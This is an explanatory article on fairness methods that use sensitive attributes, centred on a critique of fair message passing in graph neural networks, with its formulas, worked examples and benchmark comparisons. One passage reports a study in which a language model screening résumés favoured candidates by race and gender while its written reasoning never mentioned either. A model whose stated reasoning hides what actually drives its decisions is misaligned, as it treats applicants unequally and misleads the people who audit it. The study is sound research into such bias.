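# Does using sensitive attributes openly in a model's forward pass make fairness methods easier to interpret?

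## Three places where a fairness method can use a sensitive attribute

Fairness methods aim to make a model's decisions less unequal between groups of people, such as women and men. Most of them need a sensitive attribute to identify who belongs to which group. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or nationality, on which unequal treatment is a concern. Some methods use the attribute to revise the data before training, some use it during training, and others use it when the model computes an answer about someone. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) argued in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* that the last of these is the most transparent, because an auditor can see what effect the attribute had without retraining the model.

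Whether they are right matters to anyone who has to judge a lending or hiring model. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to limit the risk of its AI underwriting models disadvantaging Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest sent inaccurate and non-specific notices to people it turned down. In hiring, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). By June 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting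 HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

A model of this sort is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A very small lending model might multiply an applicant's income by one weight and their debt by another, add the results, and turn the sum into a probability of repayment. A forward pass is one run of this calculation, from an applicant's details to the answer. During training, a program looks for good weights by repeatedly running forward passes on past cases with known outcomes, scoring the errors with a formula (the training objective), and adjusting the weights slightly to lower the score. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model runs a forward pass for each new applicant.

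### Data, objective, forward pass

A fairness method can use the sensitive attribute to change the data before training starts. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes an early method that flips negative labels for members of the disadvantaged group. For example, a woman's old application marked "refuse" is relabelled "approve", and the model is then trained as usual. Other methods change the features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives the example of length of credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age. Trimming the longest histories would hide much of the age information while keeping some of the signal. Sharma's method trains an "adjuster" to make such corrections. It needs the attribute to find the features that reveal it and to train the adjuster, but not to assess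 a new applicant.

The training objective is another way in. Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, write the general form as

$$L(\mathcal{D};\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \eta R(\mathcal{D};\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\theta$ the weights. $L$ counts ordinary errors, the middle term discourages large weights, and $R$ grows as predictions depend more on the sensitive attribute. The number $\eta$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to bring $R$ down. Once training is over, $R$ has done its work and drops out. Its effect survives only in the values of the weights.

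The attribute can also enter the forward pass itself. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability of at least 0.60 from applicants in one group and 0.55 from applicants in another. An applicant who scores 0.57 gets the loan only if they are in the second group. This adjustment is a separable correction step, meaning a distinct stage whose input and output can be compared. Jiang and colleagues built such a step into the middle of a neural network, where it brings the average internal representations of two groups closer together.

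A model can also use a sensitive attribute in the forward pass without keeping that use separable. For example, a developer could give the model race as an input alongside income and debt. The weights would then mix race with the other inputs, and no single stage would isolate its effect. Some corrections in the forward pass don't require the applicant's own attribute as an input. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) worked with language models that screen résumés. They used synthetic examples to compute the direction in which a model's internal numbers differ between Black and white people. At prediction time, they moved the internal numbers for every candidate to the midpoint along that direction.

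Researchers more often sort fairness methods by stage. Pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the learning, and post-processing adjusts the predictions. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives changed thresholds as its example of post-processing. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing is attractive because any standard algorithm can train on the repaired data, while post-processing requires no retraining. Among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% used pre-processing and 17.2% used post-processing. Pre-processing, the more common of the two, can leave the attribute out of the prediction step.

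The word "explicit" means different things in different papers. Wan and colleagues call a method explicit when it writes a fairness term into the training objective, and implicit when it cleans up a model's internal representations. Jiang and colleagues say those same fairness terms leave the attribute "implicitly encoded" in the weights, so the labels are reversed between the two papers. Na Zou is an author of both, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a dispute between schools. Jiang and colleagues' argument depends on explicit use in a narrower sense, where the sensitive attribute is an input to the computation that produces each prediction.

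### Two ways to measure a gap

Judging any of these methods takes a measure of how unequal the outcomes are. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. With $\hat{y}=1$ for a positive prediction and $s$ for the group, coded as 1 or −1, Jiang and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=-1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1)\right|$$

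Wan and colleagues give an example using Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their example model gives a positive prediction to 40% of women and 70% of men, a gap of 30 percentage points. Some papers use the ratio of the two rates instead. Here it is about 57%, so the model would meet a "57% rule" but fail an 80% one.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label $y$ is positive:

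$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=-1, y=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1, y=1)\right|$$

In the same example, the model correctly classifies 50% of the women who earn above the line (three of six) and 86% of the men who do, a gap of 36 percentage points.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity can disagree even when a model makes no mistakes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Adult dataset in which 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted every label correctly would have an equal opportunity gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 20 points. A developer who chooses which gap to close is deciding what fairness requires, and choosing equal opportunity also means assuming that the recorded labels are correct.

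### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing race or sex from the data fails as a fairness remedy because other features carry the same information. A permitted feature that partly reveals the sensitive attribute is called a proxy, and Sharma lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as typical proxies in lending. Several features can also act as a proxy together even if none does alone. Earnest used a variable called the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges and universities. The variable does not include race, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that it led to disparate outcomes and announced that Earnest would stop using it.

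The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), call this situation "redundant encodings". Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which some function $g$ recovers the sensitive attribute $z$ exactly from the permitted features $x$, so that $z = g(x)$. Any rule $f(x, z)$ that uses the attribute then makes the same decisions as $f(x, g(x))$, which takes only the permitted features as input.

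Exact recovery of the sensitive attribute from the other features is rare, but some real datasets come close. Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining features and scored it by AUC. This is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also trained ordinary models on the main task without the attribute and measured the equal opportunity gap over ten runs.

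| Dataset and prediction | Attribute left out | AUC for guessing it | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 ± 0.03 |
| Adult, income | Gender | 0.93 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| NIH, disease in chest images | Gender | 1.00 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| German, credit risk | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| Compas, reoffending | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
| Folktables, employment | Race | 0.68 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |

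Gaps remain in some models that never saw the attribute, but they aren't consistently larger where the inputs reveal the attribute more accurately. Chest images reveal gender almost perfectly and the gap is close to zero, while Compas, with weak proxies, has one of the larger gaps. Strong proxies let a model pick up a bias that is already in the labels. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, the gender gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on Adult and from 0.01 to 0.09 on the chest images. On Compas and Folktables, even flipping all of those labels made no statistically significant difference.

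Proxies can also distort methods meant to improve fairness. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had always hired on work experience alone, with men averaging 11 years and women 5. They trained a group-blind model, which uses sex during training but not at prediction, to equalise hiring rates. It very nearly equalised them by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the company would previously have hired, because their hair was short, and selected some less experienced men with long hair. Lipton and colleagues concede that nobody would use hair length in a real hiring model, but any model that must treat groups differently without group membership as an input has to rely on features that correlate with it.

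Lipton and colleagues use "treatment disparity" to mean that a rule formally differs by group, and "impact disparity" to mean that outcomes differ by group. The hair-length model has no treatment disparity, since sex is not among its inputs, and almost no impact disparity. The lender with cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.55 has treatment disparity by design. Both terms come from the US legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact, but a model can satisfy the technical definition and still violate the law. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Wan and colleagues, for example, apply "disparate treatment" to two similar individuals who receive different predictions.

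### Four things people mean by "interpretable"

People may call a fairness method interpretable because its use of the sensitive attribute is visible, because the attribute's effect can be measured, because the reasons for a decision about one person make sense, or because an outsider can check any of these. A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

Anyone who reads the rule with two cutoffs can see that it uses group membership, but not how much this affects decisions. If nobody in the favoured group scores between 0.55 and 0.60, the lower cutoff changes no decisions. To measure the effect, one has to run real applicants through the rule and count the decisions that change.

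Researchers can measure how often a sensitive attribute changes a model's decisions by comparing its outputs, even when the model's use of the attribute isn't visible. Karvonen and Marks gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews 10 to 11% more often for Black and for female candidates. The researchers read the model's written reasoning for the 63 résumés where the signal had flipped the decision and found no mention of race or gender.

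A measured effect also depends on the comparison. Karvonen and Marks changed the person while keeping the same model. Jiang and colleagues instead compare a fair model's decisions about the same people with those of an unconstrained model, trained for the same task with no fairness method. The two comparisons give opposite results for the hair-length model. Changing only the sex on an application has no effect, because the model never reads it. But the model rejects experienced women whom its unconstrained version would hire.

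Understanding an individual decision is harder still. Lipton and colleagues think that group thresholds make it easier to see how a policy affects individuals, and that policy-makers could plausibly reason about these thresholds. This seems right but incomplete, and they offered it as a judgement without testing it on anyone. An applicant who scored 0.57 can learn that their group's cutoff was 0.60 and the other group's was 0.55. But the cutoffs don't explain why the applicant scored 0.57, which depends on the model's weights.

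An outsider's ability to check a model depends on what the company shares. A lender can use a rule that is easy to understand without showing it to anyone, and a rejected applicant normally sees neither the weights nor other people's results. Jiang and colleagues consider an auditor who has the finished model and some test data, including the sensitive attributes of the people in it, but not the training data or an unconstrained model for comparison.

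## Fair message passing: a correction step inside a graph neural network

Jiang and colleagues built their correction step, fair message passing (FMP), into a graph neural network, a type of model for data whose items are linked. In a social network, for example, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. An ordinary neural network would predict someone's occupation from their own profile, while a graph neural network also uses their friends' profiles.

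The model first turns each person's features into a short list of numbers, called the node's representation. In each message-passing layer, the model replaces a node's representation with a weighted average of that representation and those of the node's neighbours. After two layers, a prediction about someone depends on their friends and their friends' friends. The softmax function then converts the final numbers into a probability for each possible label.

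Averaging improves accuracy when neighbours tend to share the label that the model is predicting. But neighbours also tend to share sensitive attributes.

### How averaging can amplify group differences

An earlier version of the paper, *FMP* by Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), reports the share of edges in three datasets that join two members of the same group. Pokec-n and Pokec-z are samples from a Slovak social network, in which the sensitive attribute is a person's region and the model predicts their field of work. Same-group edges make up 95.30% of edges in Pokec-n and 95.06% in Pokec-z. The third dataset, NBA, covers about 400 basketball players and their links on Twitter. The sensitive attribute is whether a player comes from the US or overseas, and the model predicts whether he earns more than the median salary. In this dataset, 72.37% of edges join players from the same group.

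Published figures for Pokec differ. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) lists a version of Pokec-n with the same 66,569 nodes but a same-group share of only 50%. Neighbour counts in *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) support the higher number. The average person in its Pokec-n has 16.53 neighbours, of whom 0.73 come from the other region, and 46,134 people have none from the other region.

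Averaging over mostly same-group neighbours brings the groups' means closer together, but it can still make the groups easier for a classifier to tell apart because it shrinks the spread within each group much more. Suppose two groups are the same size and 95% of edges stay within a group. Each node's new representation is then about 95% own group and 5% other group, so the distance between the two means shrinks to 90% of what it was. Averaging over 17 nodes (roughly a Pokec-n member plus neighbours) cuts the standard deviation within each group to about 24% of what it was, if the nodes vary independently. Relative to that spread, the groups end up almost four times as far apart as before.

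Jiang and colleagues proved a version of this. In simplified notation, their theorem says that averaging amplifies bias whenever

$$r^2 m > 1$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the distance between the group means that remains after averaging, and $m$ is the number of nodes typically averaged for each person, using the lower of the two groups' figures. Bias means an upper bound on how much information the representation carries about group membership. With the Pokec-n numbers, the left side is about 14. At NBA's share of same-group edges, again assuming equal groups, $r$ is about 0.45. Averaging over more than five nodes is then enough, and the players have far more links than that. If half of all edges connected the two groups, averaging would make their means equal.

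The proof assumes that features follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in both groups, and that edges form independently of each other, which real friendships don't. In simulations under similar assumptions, averaging widened the demographic parity gap more when the share of same-group edges was higher. The effect was also stronger in larger graphs, denser graphs and graphs with more equal group sizes.

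Other researchers have reached the same result in different ways. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the sensitive attribute from people's features, and it was more accurate after the features were averaged than before. *BeMap* (Lin et al., 2023) showed that when a node has unequal numbers of neighbours from the two groups, averaging is expected to move it closer to its group's centre.

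But a representation can reveal group membership without producing unequal predictions. Jiang and colleagues compared graph networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges. On Pokec-z, the MLP had a demographic parity gap of 1.61 percentage points, while four common graph networks had gaps of 2.39 to 4.81. The pattern is weaker on NBA, where one of those four had a smaller gap than the MLP and another had almost the same gap.

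### What the layer tries to achieve

FMP replaces ordinary averaging with a procedure that also pulls the groups' predictions together. Jiang and colleagues start from an objective for the node representations $\mathbf{F}$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{F}}\; \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{F}^{T}\tilde{\mathbf{L}}\mathbf{F}) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{F}-\mathbf{X}_{trans}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_f\lVert\Delta_s\,SF(\mathbf{F})\rVert_1$$

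The term with $\lambda_s$ measures smoothness by adding up the squared differences between the representations of connected nodes, after adjusting for how many neighbours each has. It is small when neighbours have similar representations. The middle term keeps each node's representation close to $\mathbf{X}_{trans}$, which an MLP computed from the node's own features. Without it, smoothing could erase everything specific to a person.

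The term with $\lambda_f$ measures the gap between groups. $SF(\mathbf{F})$ contains the predicted probabilities. $\Delta_s$ is a row vector with one entry per node, equal to 1 divided by the group's size for members of one group and −1 divided by the group's size for members of the other. The product $\Delta_s SF(\mathbf{F})$ is therefore the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each label.

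This is close to the demographic parity gap but not identical. Suppose two people in one group have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and two people in the other group both have 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model gives positive predictions to half of the first group and all of the second.

The network applies this penalty every time it runs, including when it makes predictions about new data, whereas a fairness penalty in the training objective applies only during training. FMP's training objective has no fairness term. The sensitive attribute enters the calculation only through $\Delta_s$, not as a node feature. FMP therefore requires everyone's group membership at prediction time.

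### The five steps

The gap term contains absolute values, which are awkward to minimise directly. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a standard identity in which $\lambda_f|p|$ equals the largest value of $u \cdot p$ for $u$ between $-\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_f$. The layer can then keep a vector $\mathbf{u}$, with one entry per label, that sets the direction and strength of the push on the predictions. It alternates between updating $\mathbf{u}$ and updating the representations.

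Write $\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{u})$ for the gradient of $\langle \Delta_s SF(\mathbf{F}), \mathbf{u}\rangle$ with respect to $\mathbf{F}$, calculated at the layer's starting point $\mathbf{F}^k$. One layer then does the following:

1. Aggregate. Average over neighbours and mix in the node's original representation: $\mathbf{X}_{agg} = \gamma\mathbf{X}_{trans} + (1-\gamma)\tilde{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{F}^k$. The matrix $\tilde{\mathbf{A}}$ holds the averaging weights.
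2. Make a provisional correction using the old vector: $\bar{\mathbf{F}} = \mathbf{X}_{agg} - \gamma\,\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{u}^k)$.
3. Measure the group gap that remains and add it to the vector: $\bar{\mathbf{u}} = \mathbf{u}^k + \beta\,\Delta_s SF(\bar{\mathbf{F}})$.
4. Clip any entry of the vector whose size exceeds $\lambda_f$, keeping its sign. The result is $\mathbf{u}^{k+1}$.
5. Discard the provisional correction and make the final one with the new vector: $\mathbf{F}^{k+1} = \mathbf{X}_{agg} - \gamma\,\mathbf{G}(\mathbf{u}^{k+1})$.

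The step sizes are $\gamma = 1/(1+\lambda_s)$ and $\beta = 1/(2\gamma)$. (The 2022 version prints $\lambda_f$ instead of $\lambda_s$ in the formula for $\gamma$. This looks like a misprint, because the aggregation formula in step 1 follows from the objective only with $\lambda_s$.)

For node $i$ and label $j$, with predicted probability $f_{ij}$, the gradient is

$$G_{ij} = \Delta_{s,i}\, f_{ij}\Big(u_j - \sum_k f_{ik}u_k\Big)$$

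With two labels, the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ are equal and opposite. If $u$ is the entry for label 1 and $p$ is the node's probability of label 1, the gradient for label 1 is $2\Delta_{s,i}\,u\,p(1-p)$, and the gradient for the other label is its negative. The sign of $\Delta_{s,i}$ depends on the group, so the correction pushes the two groups in opposite directions. Because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, the correction moves uncertain predictions more than confident ones.

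In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer MLP computes the starting representations, and two rounds of these five steps follow, with no trainable weights in either round. The method is claimed to be transparent because the representations just before and just after the correction are both available in the forward pass.

### One layer by hand

Suppose a graph has four nodes, two in each group. Their probabilities of label 1 are 0.8 and 0.6 in one group, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other. We assume that aggregation changes nothing, that $\mathbf{u}$ starts at zero, and that $\lambda_f$ is large enough that clipping has no effect. We set $\lambda_s = 1$, which gives $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$.

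The provisional correction is zero because $\mathbf{u}$ is zero. The group averages for label 1 are 0.7 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.3 for label 1 and −0.3 for the other label. Adding $\beta$ times these gaps to $\mathbf{u}$ gives $\mathbf{u} = (0.3, -0.3)$.

For the first node, $\Delta_{s,i}$ is 1/2 because its group has two members. The gradient for label 1 is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.048$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives 0.024, so the node's score for label 1 falls by 0.024 and its score for the other label rises by 0.024. Applying softmax to the new scores gives a probability of about 0.792 for label 1.

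| Node | Group | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| 2 | A | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| 3 | B | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| 4 | B | 0.300 | 0.313 |

The gap between the averages falls from 0.300 to about 0.271, so one layer removes roughly a tenth of it. Node 3 started exactly on the 0.5 line and is now on the positive side.

### The same calculation on a large graph

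The first node's correction contained a factor of 1/2 because its group had two nodes. Pokec-n and Pokec-z each have about 67,000 nodes. If such a graph were split into two equal groups, the factor would be 1/33,500. With every other number unchanged, the first node's probability would fall from 0.8 to about 0.7999995. Even on a graph the size of NBA, it would fall only to about 0.79992.

A higher $\lambda_f$ would not help, because in the printed formulas it only caps the entries of $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ starts at zero and grows by at most $\beta$ in each of two layers, no entry can exceed $2\beta = 1+\lambda_s$, which is 2 when $\lambda_s = 1$. Jiang and colleagues tried $\lambda_f = 0$ and values from 5 to 1,000. With $\lambda_s = 1$, all the non-zero values would give identical results.

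This calculation uses the published formulas, and the trained models may behave differently. The released code may rescale the correction, for example by multiplying it by the number of nodes. There is some reason to suspect this, because Jiang and colleagues describe $\lambda_f$ as setting the step size of the update and report that choosing it well improves the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If the code does follow the formulas, the correction can hardly be responsible for the method's low gaps, which must come from something else in the network or its tuning. Anyone relying on FMP would need to compare the code with the formulas to know which is true.

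### Results on Pokec and NBA

Jiang and colleagues compared FMP with the MLP and with several plain graph networks, which have no fairness method. They ran each model five times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and the demographic parity gap in percentage points with its standard deviation.

| Network | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z gap | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n gap | NBA accuracy | NBA gap |
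|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70.48 | 1.61 ± 1.29 | 72.48 | 1.53 ± 0.89 | 65.56 | 22.37 ± 1.87 |
| GCN | 71.78 | 3.25 ± 2.35 | 73.09 | 3.48 ± 0.47 | 61.90 | 23.70 ± 2.74 |
| GAT | 69.76 | 2.39 ± 0.62 | 71.00 | 3.71 ± 2.15 | 57.78 | 20.12 ± 16.18 |
| SGC | 71.24 | 4.81 ± 0.30 | 71.46 | 2.22 ± 0.29 | 63.17 | 22.56 ± 3.94 |
| APPNP | 66.91 | 3.90 ± 0.69 | 69.80 | 1.98 ± 1.30 | 63.80 | 26.51 ± 3.33 |
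| JKNet | 66.89 | 1.28 ± 0.96 | 63.59 | 1.91 ± 2.14 | 67.94 | 27.80 ± 8.41 |
| FMP | 70.50 | 0.81 ± 0.40 | 72.16 | 0.66 ± 0.40 | 73.33 | 18.92 ± 2.28 |

FMP has the smallest demographic parity gap on all three datasets, and its accuracy is at most 1.3 points below that of the most accurate network. The improvement over GCN on Pokec-n, and over SGC on both Pokec graphs, is much larger than the variation between runs. The improvement over the MLP on the Pokec graphs is less clear, since FMP's gap is smaller by less than one point, about as much as the MLP's gap varies between runs. The two have almost the same accuracy there. On NBA, FMP still has a gap of nearly 19 points.

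In the paper's table, FMP does not always have the smallest equal opportunity gap, so the text is wrong to say that it "consistently" has the lowest bias on both fairness measures. On Pokec-n, JKNet's gap is 0.70 points and FMP's is 1.47, though few people would prefer JKNet there because it is much less accurate. GAT also has a slightly smaller gap than FMP on NBA (13.00 against 13.33), but GAT's results vary so much between runs that this difference means little.

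The headline improvements have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues say that FMP cuts the demographic parity gap on Pokec-z by 49.69% relative to the best baseline, but they calculated that from the MLP's gap of 1.61. JKNet has a smaller gap of 1.28, and the reduction relative to it is about 37%. The 2022 version gives the same percentage and has no JKNet row, so the researchers probably added the row later without updating the percentage.

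APPNP is the most informative comparison because it uses the same averaging rule as FMP's step 1, so FMP without the correction would be a kind of APPNP. FMP is 3.6 points more accurate than APPNP on Pokec-z and 9.5 points more accurate on NBA. There is no obvious reason for a fairness correction to raise accuracy that much, so some of the difference probably comes from tuning, and the same could be true of the difference in their fairness gaps. The best test would compare FMP with the same network, tuned in the same way, but with $\lambda_f$ set to zero.

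Jiang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the demographic parity gap for networks trained with a fairness penalty or against an adversary trained to predict the sensitive attribute. They report that FMP offered a better trade-off than many of these networks. FMP took about 47% longer to run than the MLP on Pokec-n and 15% longer on Pokec-z, but less time than APPNP on both.

Jiang and colleagues describe accuracy and demographic parity as "extremely sensitive" to the smoothness parameter $\lambda_s$. On the Pokec graphs, more smoothing usually raised both accuracy and the demographic parity gap. On NBA, it usually raised the gap and lowered accuracy, because linked players often have different labels. Low bias from FMP therefore depends partly on how much the model uses the graph. At $\lambda_s = 0$, $\gamma$ is 1 and the aggregation step ignores the neighbours completely.

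### GMMD and later tests

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023) proposed a variant called GMMD in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*. GMMD keeps the smoothness objective but replaces the gap between average probabilities with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole distribution of representations in the two groups. In each layer, a node adds the representations of nodes from the other group and subtracts those of nodes from its own group, with larger weights for nodes that are already more similar to it. A simpler version, GMMD-S, uses only the nodes from the other group.

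The weights in GMMD's printed formulas also shrink as the groups grow, so the same question about the size of the correction applies. During training, Zhu and colleagues apply the correction to a random sample with equal numbers from each group.

Both methods were tested on three datasets: German (credit applicants, with gender as the sensitive attribute), Credit (card users, with age) and Bail (defendants, with race). The table gives demographic parity gaps over five runs.

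| Dataset | GCN | FMP | GMMD | GMMD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 35.17 ± 7.27 | 6.48 ± 4.40 | 2.09 ± 1.60 | 0.90 ± 0.44 |
| Credit | 12.86 ± 0.09 | 5.20 ± 5.42 | 1.55 ± 1.99 | 2.27 ± 1.75 |
| Bail | 7.35 ± 0.72 | 6.85 ± 0.19 | 2.83 ± 1.99 | 1.68 ± 1.34 |

FMP had a much smaller average gap than GCN on German and Credit, although its results on Credit varied widely. On Bail, it barely improved on GCN. Averaged over all the accuracy and fairness measures, FMP ranked slightly below plain GCN, while GMMD ranked first. The researchers who ran these tests had a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully than FMP.

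An additional experiment on German suggests that much of the improvement has little to do with fairness corrections. When Zhu and colleagues removed GMMD's fairness term and kept the smoothing, the gap was 6.09 points, far below GCN's 35.17. When they also removed the smoothing, it was 2.92, not far above the full method's 2.09. So most of the drop came from changing the network. The version with smoothing but no fairness term is also essentially FMP without its correction, and its gap of 6.09 is close to the 6.48 they measured for FMP, as one would expect if FMP's correction were tiny. But this is only a hint, because it comes from one dataset, with different tuning and a lot of variation between runs.

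The datasets are a weakness. Sasaki points out that Credit and Bail began as ordinary tables, and researchers created the edges by linking similar records. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) reports that on many datasets in this field, a plain MLP can beat graph networks on both accuracy and fairness. Jiang and colleagues also noticed the MLP doing well on Credit and Bail. A method that limits the damage from averaging over neighbours is of little use when a model can do well without them.

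More recent results for FMP are mixed. *FairGE* (2026) compared it with GCN on three datasets. FMP had a larger demographic parity gap on one (7.10 points against 5.19 for GCN) and a smaller gap on the other two (5.81 against 8.61, and 4.44 against 7.12). SGFormer and Polynormer, two newer graph models with no fairness component, had smaller average gaps than FMP on all three. *FairGE* is about social networks with incomplete data, which may put FMP at a disadvantage because it needs everyone's sensitive attribute.

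Little neutral evidence is available to settle the ranking. Sasaki's 2025 benchmark of eight methods on nine graphs included neither FMP nor GMMD. Such rankings are fragile, though, because the benchmark's results depended strongly on which graph network a method was attached to and on the rule for deciding when to stop training. *FnRGNN* (2025) used both FMP and GMMD as baselines for predicting continuous values, such as an NBA player's minutes per game. Jiang and colleagues did not design FMP for this task, since its correction relies on softmax probabilities for a set of labels.

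The closest successor to FMP is *FairProp* by Kariotakis and Konar (2026). They call FMP the only earlier method to put the sensitive attribute directly into the aggregation step, although GMMD does this too. Their main criticism is that the softmax makes FMP's gap term non-convex, so it may have several low points, and it is unclear whether the steps lead to the best solution. They also find FMP complicated to tune.

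FairProp starts from APPNP and limits the distance between the groups' average representations. After each round of averaging over neighbors, it moves the representations by the smallest amount that satisfies the limit. In the strictest version, the two group averages must be equal. If the two groups are the same size, every node's representation then moves by half the difference between the averages, regardless of the graph's size.

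Groups with equal average representations can still receive different average predictions. Kariotakis and Konar proved that the difference between groups' average predicted probabilities is limited by the distance between their average representations and the spread within each group. The spread matters because softmax is nonlinear, so a group's average probability depends on more than its average score. FairProp can therefore also penalise the spread. When the model predicts a continuous value with a linear formula, the spread has no effect and equal average representations are enough. In tests against 18 other methods, FairProp had the smallest demographic parity gap when predicting labels, and a gap of exactly zero between average predictions when predicting continuous values.

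## What "transparency in fairness" means and whether the method has it

Jiang and colleagues claim that FMP has an advantage besides its accuracy and fairness scores, because an auditor can see what the sensitive attribute did. They call this property transparency in fairness, though they initially gave the term a different meaning.

In the 2022 version, Jiang and colleagues called FMP transparent because a reader can follow the correction's formula in three stages: it converts representations to probabilities, adjusts those probabilities, and converts the result back to representations. Its main text doesn't formally define transparency or make any argument about auditors. The version submitted to ICLR 2023 added the word to the title, *Fair Graph Message Passing with Transparency*. In the 2024 AAAI version, the three-stage account is called "interpretation", and transparency now refers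 to what an auditor can learn from a finished model. The word is no longer in the title, and the formal definition is in the appendix.

### The argument

Put together from the paper's discussion and appendix, the argument runs as follows:

1. The influence of a sensitive attribute is the difference between the fair model and the model that the developer would have got without using the attribute.
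2. An auditor has the fair model and some test data, but not the training data or the unconstrained model.
3. Methods that act during training, such as fairness penalties, leave the attribute's influence in the weights. Changing the attribute would have changed the weights, so finding its influence requires retraining.
4. Methods that revise the data leave the influence in the revised data, where it is equally hard to isolate.
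5. FMP uses the attribute only in its correction step, which is separate from the MLP and from the averaging over neighbours.
6. Every forward pass produces both the input and the output of that step.
7. An auditor can therefore find the attribute's influence in FMP by comparing the two, without retraining anything.

Premises 3 and 4 are about other methods, and later sections test both premises. Premise 5 is the main problem, because it is true of a trained network making predictions but not of training.

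### The definition

Jiang and colleagues define influence as

$$M(f_{\theta^*}, \mathcal{D}_{test}) - M(f_{\theta_0}, \mathcal{D}_{test})$$

where $f_{\theta^*}$ is the trained fair model, $f_{\theta_0}$ is the unconstrained model, and $\mathcal{D}_{test}$ is the test data, including people's sensitive attributes and true labels. $M$ is any measurement of a model on that data, such as its predictions or its test loss. The unconstrained model must make no use of the attribute at all, whether in the data, the training objective or a later adjustment. A method has transparency in fairness if an auditor can obtain this difference from $f_{\theta^*}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{test}$ alone.

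The measured influence depends heavily on the choice of $M$. Suppose a fair lending model approves 620 of 1,000 applicants and the unconstrained model approves 600. If $M$ counts approvals, the influence is 20. But the fair model might have approved 70 people whom the unconstrained model would refuse, and refused 50 whom it would approve. If $M$ is the full list of decisions, the influence is 120 changed outcomes. The definition allows both choices, and an auditor who looked only at the number of approvals would miss most of the changed decisions.

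Chance also affects the comparison. Networks start training from random weights, so two training runs can give different predictions even without a fairness method. On NBA, for example, GAT's demographic parity gap had a standard deviation of 16 points. A difference between one fair model and one unconstrained model therefore reflects both the attribute's influence and chance, and separating the two would take many runs of each model.

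*Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning* (2020) had already compared a fair model with an unconstrained one. It trained one model with a fairness method and one without, then labeled individual predictions "fair" or "unfair" by comparing the two models' outputs on the same test data. The paper keeps the quotation marks throughout and warns that the labels are not a ground truth about fairness. The same caution applies to influence as Jiang and colleagues define it, because a changed decision is evidence that the fairness method affected someone, but not that the new decision is right.

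They separate transparency in fairness from model interpretability, which is about how a model reaches its predictions. Some models, such as decision trees, are interpretable on their own, while others need an external tool. They see transparency in fairness as more like the interpretability of a decision tree, because a method either has it or doesn't. They call interpretability "static" because it concerns a finished model, whereas transparency concerns the "dynamic" process by which the sensitive attribute makes a model fair.

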